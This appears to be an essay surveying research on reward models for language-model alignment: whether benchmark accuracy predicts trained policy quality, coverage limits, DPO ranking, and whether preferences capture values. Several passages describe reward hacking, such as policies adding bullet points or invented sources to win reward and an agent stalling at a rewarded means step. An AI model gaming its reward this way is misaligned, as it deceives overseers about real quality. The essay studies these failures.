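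The choice of benchmark can matter just as much. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies with GRPO, another policy gradient algorithm. Accuracy on the paper's own cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10%. The reward models and policies were the same, so the difference must come from the test pairs.

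*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes how Nvidia trained a family of reasoning models, also reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily produce a better chatbot. The reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. A 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make the policy's answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length stable and gave better results.

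### Two judges with the same accuracy

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) found an extreme case in which two reward models had nearly identical accuracy but opposite results. Both were *generative* reward models, which are language models that write an explanation before choosing a response. Lai and colleagues used each one to train a policy from Qwen3-8B. With Qwen3-14B as the reward model, the policy kept improving on benchmarks of math, coding, instruction following and conversation. With RRM-32B, the policy's average benchmark score collapsed even as the reward kept rising.

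| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | Preference Proxy Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |
| Accuracy of RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices with an unsound reason, Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Correct choices with an unsound reason, RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

The last two rows suggest why. In one of the paper's examples, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and uses a bulleted list, and the other is clinical. A judge that prefers the sympathetic response because of its bullet points ranks the pair correctly, but a policy trained with that judge can earn reward by adding bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

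To count such cases, Lai and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, check whether each explanation mentioned the main reason for preferring the better response. They calculated a *fidelity score*, the share of pairs for which a judge made the right choice for the right reason. This score predicted policy results far better than accuracy did, with correlations above 0.9.

However, the comparison depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B. The paper lists policy scores for six other judges, and the correlations for those six look quite different.

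| Correlation with policy results | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | Preference Proxy Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, as reported | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity score, as reported | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity score, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Without RRM-32B, accuracy is a reasonable predictor and the fidelity score is only somewhat better. The collapse still matters because accuracy alone would have given a developer no warning. But it is evidence that accuracy can miss an occasional collapse, not that accuracy is nearly useless in general.

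The fidelity score may partly measure how closely a judge's reasoning resembles Gemini's, because Gemini wrote or compiled the reference explanations and also checked the judges' explanations against them. In addition, a judge's written explanation may not reflect what determined its choice.

### Responses that the test never sampled

Accuracy is an average over the test pairs, but training changes which responses the policy gives. A reward model can therefore have low error on its data and still lead to a policy with high regret (lost true reward), as Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. This is known as the *coverage* problem.

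Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by how much more likely the new policy makes any response:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the reward model's scores are off by $\varepsilon$ on average for test responses drawn from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the new policy is at most $C$ times as likely as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to produce any given response, the reward model's average error on the new policy's responses is at most $C\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $C$ is 10, the error is at most 0.1. If $C$ is 10,000, the limit is 100, which is no help if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

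Best-of-n sampling keeps $C$ small. It picks one of n draws, so no response becomes more than n times as likely. Policy gradient training has no such limit, which helps explain why accuracy predicts its results less well.

Suppose a reward model's only flaw is that it scores confident answers with an invented source 1 point above all others, and the starting policy gives such an answer once in 10,000 tries. The reward model's accuracy would be at least 99.98%, and best-of-16 sampling would select one of these answers on at most 0.16% of prompts. But with a KL penalty of 0.05, as Malik and colleagues used, the policy that maximizes the training objective would give such an answer more than 99.9% of the time.

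Limiting the KL divergence doesn't solve the problem, because $C$ can be huge even when the divergence is small. Suppose a response has a probability of two in a million under the starting policy and 10% under the new one, and the relative probabilities of the other responses stay the same. The KL divergence is only about 1, but $C$ is 50,000. Best-of-6 sampling has about the same KL divergence, but its $C$ is at most 6.

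A better training algorithm can't fully remove the problem either. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that for any method of using a reward model, there are cases where regret can't fall below a bound that depends on the reward model's error and on how well the starting policy covers good responses. More labels of the same kind may not help, because a reward model that can't represent the true reward exactly usually has one best fit for the starting policy's responses and another for later responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that training may then miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

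The test doesn't have to include the exact responses that the policy will give. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) argue that it's enough for the data to include every relevant combination of features, provided that those features fully determine the reward. If the answers to work-related questions in a dataset are always formal, we can't tell from the labels whether people would prefer informal ones. Similarly, if bullet points and sympathy appear together, a judge that relies on bullet points looks accurate, but training can produce responses that have one without the other.

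Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, looked for weaknesses in reward models by testing them where they disagree most. They took 1,000 prompts with five responses each, chose the ten strongest disagreements between each pair of ten reward models, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge which model was right. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average on RewardBench 2 in 2025, came last, matching Claude's judgment on 25% of its response pairs. The winner, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, matched it on 92%.

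These percentages aren't comparable to ordinary accuracies. When two reward models disagree about a pair, only one can be right, so the average has to be close to 50%. It's also unclear whether the new ranking is a better guide to training. The top-ranked reward model was one of the nine that Frick and colleagues tested, and the policy trained with it scored slightly below the starting model.

### When the policy does the ranking

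In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues also measured whether preference training teaches the policy itself to rank responses. They counted a pair as correct if the policy gave the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested ranked less than 60% of pairs correctly in common datasets. On one dataset, four well-known models got 40% to 42% right, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for length. Perfect training on accurate preference rates would have given accuracies of 93% to 99% at typical settings.

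The starting policy explains much of this gap. If it makes the rejected response $e^c$ times as likely as the chosen one, DPO corrects the order only when the loss on that pair falls to

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta c)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull toward the starting policy. Training starts with a loss of 0.69 on every pair. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 20$, the loss must fall to 0.13 before the order changes. Until then, training can reduce the loss without correcting the pair. In one experiment, DPO had corrected less than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time the loss on new data reached its minimum.

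A policy with low ranking accuracy can still write well. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge (here GPT-4) prefers the policy's response to another model's. Both rose early in DPO training, but as the policy moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

Song and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation a few days later. DPO learns only from a fixed set of responses, so nothing in its training directly limits the probability of responses outside that set. They proved that DPO can fail unless the starting policy covers every policy that training could produce. For methods that sample new responses during training, the starting policy needs to cover only policies within the KL limit. DPO did better on summarization and general chat when they added a KL penalty based on new samples.

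### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Reward models | Method | Relationship with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Correlation of 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Correlation of 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Correlation of up to 0.80 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Levels off |
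| Lai and colleagues | Apparently 7 | Reinforcement learning | Correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how far each method moves the policy. Best-of-n sampling stays close to the starting policy and has the highest correlations. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the reward models scored only responses from the starting model, so training never exposed them to unfamiliar ones. In policy gradient training, the reward model has to score whatever the policy produces, and the correlations are less consistent.

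The correlation also depends on the range of reward models compared, and it is stronger when a study includes very poor ones than when it includes only good ones. Without the weakest reward models, Malik and colleagues would have found almost no relationship between accuracy and PPO results among models that suited the policy. The judges in Lai and colleagues' comparison all had accuracies between about 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, so other differences between them could more easily determine the outcome.

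Ranking accuracy also counts every error equally, although some do more damage in training than others. Shang and colleagues found that measures that allow for this usually predict policy gradient results better, though the correlation can still be weak.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by continuing to measure accuracy as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for questions with an answer key, using 25,600 of the policy's answers from each training run. The reward scored a correct answer above an incorrect one about 96% of the time. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps, which showed no sign of reward hacking. Doing the same for human preferences would require new labels throughout training, and those labels would have the same biases and blind spots as the original ones.

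## Would a reward that matched people's preferences capture their values?

If a reward model ordered every pair of responses as people do, and people's labels contained no errors, cycles or disagreements, its ranking accuracy would be 100% on any set of test pairs. But the model would capture people's values only if their preferences reflected those values.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which proposed that AI assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless, describes alignment as roughly the overlap between how two agents rank outcomes. By that definition, a reward with perfect ranking accuracy would seem perfectly aligned with people if their preferences were the ranking that counts. The paper leaves open whether that ranking should be people's actual preferences, the preferences they would have under ideal conditions, their wellbeing, or an ethical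 ranking.

Researchers often skip this question. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They chose these papers from those citing four influential works, including the InstructGPT paper, so the sample probably overrepresents methods based on preferences.

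### Six possible targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes six targets an AI system could follow. To see how they differ, suppose a student asks a chatbot to write an essay due tomorrow. The chatbot could write the essay, offer an outline with advice, or refuse. The table gives a plausible order of these responses for each target, and the accuracy of two reward models. Model 1 ranks them essay, outline, refusal. Model 2 ranks them outline, refusal, essay.

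| Target | What the AI system does | Order of the responses | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user says | Essay, outline, refusal | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means | Essay, outline, refusal | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behavior shows they prefer | Essay, outline, refusal | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | Outline, essay, refusal | 2/3 | 2/3 |
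| Interests | What is best for the user | Outline, refusal, essay | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Values | What is morally right, as the individual or society defines it | Outline, refusal, essay | 1/3 | 3/3 |

A student who learned that the exam covers the same material might prefer the outline to the essay, but would still prefer the essay to a refusal. For the student's education, a refusal may be better than the essay, because the student then has to do the work. The school's rules against cheating also favor a refusal over the essay, but for a different reason. Interests and values can also conflict. Gabriel's example is theft, which may benefit the thief even though the thief has no right to steal.

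The accuracy formula is the same in every row, and only the labels change. Each reward model ranks all three pairs correctly for some targets and gets two wrong for others. A developer can't use the scores to decide which target to choose.

### The case for preferences

People usually know more about their own lives than a developer does, and a reward that follows their choices relies on that knowledge. Any other target requires somebody to decide when people are wrong about what they want. For example, some philosophers hold that it is irrational to spend one's life counting blades of grass, even if one sincerely wants to. Gabriel points out that people who think goals can be rational or irrational still disagree about which goals are rational.

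Preferences also have practical advantages. Gabriel notes that an AI system can observe the behavior that reveals them, that economists have studied this approach in depth, and that considering other people's preferences could stop a system from doing things nobody wants.

Someone can defend preferences as a target without defending every choice people make. If a patient picks a treatment because of a false belief about its side effects, the target can be what the patient would choose after learning the facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize preferences as a target, accept that this solves part of the problem and that AI systems might also infer what people would want after further reflection.

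For groups, the best-known argument is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that every person, and the AI system, satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, which imply that an agent acts as if it maximizes the average value of a utility function. It also assumes that people share the same beliefs, and that the AI system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system's utility for an outcome $x$ must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

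$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

If people share the same beliefs, a system that doesn't maximize some weighted sum of their utilities must either violate the axioms of expected utility or sometimes go against a unanimous preference. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a decision-maker who is equally likely to turn out to be any of the people.

That gives anyone who already accepts preferences as the target a strong reason to aggregate them. But the theorem assumes that unanimous preferences deserve to be followed, so it can't show that they do. It also assumes that everyone has complete preferences, which may be false if some options are incommensurable.

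Halpern and Micha (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, offer a less demanding view. They describe alignment as finding fair principles for taking account of the diverse values people actually hold. On this view, preferences matter because ignoring them would be unfair, whether or not they fit a utility function.

### Preferences leave out reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' first objection is that preferences don't include the reasons behind them. A preference only ranks one option above another. Concepts such as honesty, health and humor also carry information about what makes an option good, and people form many of their preferences by applying these concepts. A preference label records only the last of three stages in the paper's model of a decision, in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against each other where possible,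 and then chooses.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice produces the same label whether she likes the taste of vegetables or dislikes it but wants to be healthy. In the first case an assistant should cook vegetables more often, while in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

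More labels would help, since offering Alice healthy ice cream would reveal her reason. A reward model that ranked every possible pair correctly could predict her choices without her reasons. The objection is stronger against real reward models, which have to generalize from limited data, than against a perfect one. But even a perfect ranking can go out of date. If Alice learned that the vegetables were unhealthy, someone who knew her reason could predict that she would change her mind, while a stored ranking would stay the same.

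One response is to ask people for the reasons behind their preferences. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses a language model to combine these reasons into principles for AI systems. However, it instructs the model not to highlight contextual details, so a principle can leave out the circumstances that made a reason apply.

### When the reward treats means as ends

Marklund and colleagues show that missing reasons can cause serious harm even when the labeler chooses sensibly and the reward model predicts those choices perfectly. In their example, an agent moves between three states. The common state has a reward of 0. The next state has a reward of −1 but leads to the goal, which has a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state.

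Suppose the goal is worth 20, and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with probability 1/15. An agent that always tries to move on averages 17 steps per round and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step. An agent that stops at the useful step earns −1 per step forever, the worst possible result.

A labeler who thinks ahead will prefer the useful step, which leads to the goal, to the common state. Marklund and colleagues assume that choices depend on each state's *value*, which includes the rewards expected later. The standard training method treats choices as if they depended only on immediate rewards, so with unlimited comparisons of single moves from the same state, it learns a reward equal to the value plus a constant. The table uses the constant that gives the common state a score of 0.

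| | Common state | Useful step | Goal | Average if the agent keeps moving | Average if it stops at the useful step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 | 2.1 | 16.8 |

An agent trained on the learned reward will stop at the useful step, since 16.8 is far more than the 2.1 it would average by moving on. With these numbers, even a reward made up of 13% value and 87% true reward leads to the worst policy.

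The learned reward exactly predicts how often the labeler makes each choice, so no other reward could be more accurate on the labels. It ranks two of the three pairs of states in the same order as the true reward, but reverses the order of the common state and the useful step. The true reward would count as wrong on that pair in a test made from the labeler's choices.

Marklund and colleagues prove this only for a small, artificial environment. The agent must be able to stay at the useful step, and the goal must be hard to revisit. When labelers compare longer sequences of moves, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. The result also applies less directly to chatbots, where RLHF usually scores one response at a time. A comparable failure might occur if labelers preferred clarifying questions because they lead to better answers later. A policy rewarded for the questions themselves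 could keep asking them.

### Which preferences should count?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that expected utility theory provides no standard for which preferences are acceptable. It requires preferences to be consistent, and someone who consistently wants to humiliate a colleague meets that requirement. A reward model could predict this person's choices perfectly and be used to train a policy that helps humiliate the colleague.

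Gabriel describes three kinds of preferences that cause trouble. People sometimes want things that harm them, for example because of addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, and satisfying those preferences could restrict others' freedom. And people with few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve. A career adviser trained on their choices might recommend only modest jobs, and they might be satisfied with the advice.

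*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment. Relying on informed preferences avoids some mistakes, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that preferences don't determine what counts as "full information" or when addiction or pressure should disqualify a choice. Developers need other values to settle these questions.

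This is a good argument against treating preferences as the final authority on people's values, but developers could still use them as the main evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that preferences are informative about values. The disagreement is mostly about what to do when preferences and values conflict.

Such conflicts can also arise over time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that training labels record preferences at one time, while users and society continue to change. If someone's preferences change because they learned something, that is a reason to follow the later ones, but if the preferences simply drift, neither set is better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system optimizing for current preferences might also shift or manipulate them.

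### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow the norms of its social role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general assistant should do what a good assistant does. They say a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, respects the values behind their requests, and considers other people. In the essay example, a tutor should favor the outline, while a speechwriting service should usually deliver finished text.

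Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works this way in practice. Developers ask labelers how well a response follows instructions or whether it is harmful, and labelers can answer without considering which response they would personally like to receive. The paper's term for these is *goodness-of-a-kind* judgments.

The question developers ask can therefore change the target. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. If asked instead whether a model should do this, taking the law and the authors into account, many of the same people might say no. A reward model trained on answers to the first question could predict more of those answers very accurately and still be wrong about answers to the second.

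Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected by a system that serves many people to negotiate its norms. They expect this to be easier than agreeing on how to rank all outcomes. If negotiation fails, developers could use norms that people would hypothetically accept, or let groups run separate systems where this does little harm to others.

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) also reject preferences as the target but don't trust negotiation, because people with harmful values could agree on harmful norms. They propose that AI systems aim for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Developers would test competence by results, such as whether a medical recommendation improved patients' health, instead of by labelers' approval.

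Rewarding results still requires someone to choose which results count. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that educational advice could be judged by earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they leave that choice to users and to debate over legitimate tradeoffs. Results alone also can't distinguish honest help from a useful lie. If exaggerating a treatment's benefits makes patients more likely to take it, rewarding health outcomes will encourage exaggeration. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit instead of weighing it against good results. They do compromise on how strictly to enforce it, allowing an assistant to write a persuasive sales pitch but not to invent a testimonial.

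### When norms conflict

The norms of a single role can conflict. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) notes that it remains unclear whether being helpful, honest or harmless should come first when they conflict. People also have several roles at once. In *RoleConflictBench*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2025) describe a researcher who is about to miss an important deadline when their child needs to go to the emergency room. They argue that such dilemmas have no single correct answer, because the right choice depends on details such as whether the other parent can help.

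To test language models anyway, they wrote 13,914 stories about conflicts between 65 roles and varied how urgent each role's situation was. Their reference rule is that the more urgent situation should take priority. For each pair of roles, the rate at which the model chooses one role should therefore be 1 when that role's situation is more urgent, 0.5 when both are equally urgent, and 0 when it is less urgent. The score is the sum of the squared errors in these three cases, multiplied by 100. It is 0 for perfect agreement with the rule, 50 for random choices, and 125 for always choosing the same role in each pair.

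Ten models scored between 72 and 86. These scores don't establish that the models did worse than chance, as Shin and colleagues conclude, because squaring the errors penalizes a consistent preference for one role more than random guessing. A model that followed the rule for 40% of role pairs and always chose its favorite role in the rest would score 75, yet it would pick the more urgent side 70% of the time when urgency differed, compared with 50% for guessing.

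The reference rule also contains a value judgment. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark in 98% of 300 cases about which situation was more urgent, but the researchers didn't ask them which role should come first. Someone could reasonably put a less urgent duty to their child ahead of a more urgent one at work.

*Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that giving a model a role, such as "judge" or "mother", can guide it better than a list of principles, because a role also suggests how to apply its values. Its theoretical argument covers the ideal case, where someone has already chosen an appropriate role. A judge and a mother might rank the same two responses differently, so the choice of role again determines the labels.

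### Labels from written principles

Developers can also state the target in writing. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model compares responses using a list of principles, and its choices serve as labels. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that the model applies one randomly drawn principle at a time. If two principles favor different responses and are equally likely to be drawn, each response is equally likely to be labeled the better one.

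Principles can therefore disagree just as labelers do. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats each principle as a voter that chooses the response it favors. Three principles could then produce a Condorcet cycle, as the three labelers did in the earlier example.

Some benchmarks avoid the conflict by testing principles one at a time. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called RABench, built from 50 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of responses. It reused prompts from RewardBench but discarded the responses and labels. Ten language models wrote new responses, and four language models ranked these by how well they followed a principle. An algorithm then looked for the longest ranking that enough of the judges supported, for example three of the four.

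Two people checked each ranking, and the researchers kept only the 1,002 that both approved, which contain 31,806 pairs. This filter removed some of the hardest comparisons. The two people agreed 89% of the time, but the paper's kappa statistic of 0.57 implies that they would have agreed about 74% of the time by chance.

High accuracy on RABench shows that a reward model can apply the principle it is given. The same model could correctly rank two responses in one order under a principle that favors detail and in the reverse order under one that favors brevity. It could be just as accurate with a principle that favors flattery. This flexibility is useful because developers can change the target without training a new reward model, but they still have to decide which principle to use.

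*RLBFF* (2025) introduces PrincipleBench, a set of 487 response pairs in which one response satisfies a principle, such as avoiding repetition, and the other doesn't. These labels are probably more reliable than general preference labels because the question is narrower. But the benchmark doesn't test how a reward model would choose between a repetitive response that is correct and a concise one that is wrong.

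Applying a principle also takes judgment. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case, and cites evidence that they conflict or favor neither response for a substantial share of preference labels. In an example from Buyl and colleagues, a user reports feeling tired and having trouble concentrating, and the principles are to be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce anxiety. A response that says the user is certainly healthy may reduce anxiety, but it is the least accurate. An annotator's choice depends on which principle they put first, and the label doesn't record that.

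Ranking accuracy can hide such priorities. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness favor the same response in 80 of 100 pairs and conflict in the other 20, and labelers side with harmlessness in 15 of those 20. A reward model that always puts harmlessness first would be 95% accurate. One that always puts helpfulness first would still be 85% accurate, even though the two models would disagree on all 20 conflicts.

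Buyl and colleagues compared labels with the choice each principle would favor, and measured which principles the labels followed when principles conflicted. In two datasets of safety labels, they found that annotators had much freedom to decide and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models trained on human preferences could closely reproduce the annotators' priorities, but RLHF didn't reliably transfer those priorities to the language model.
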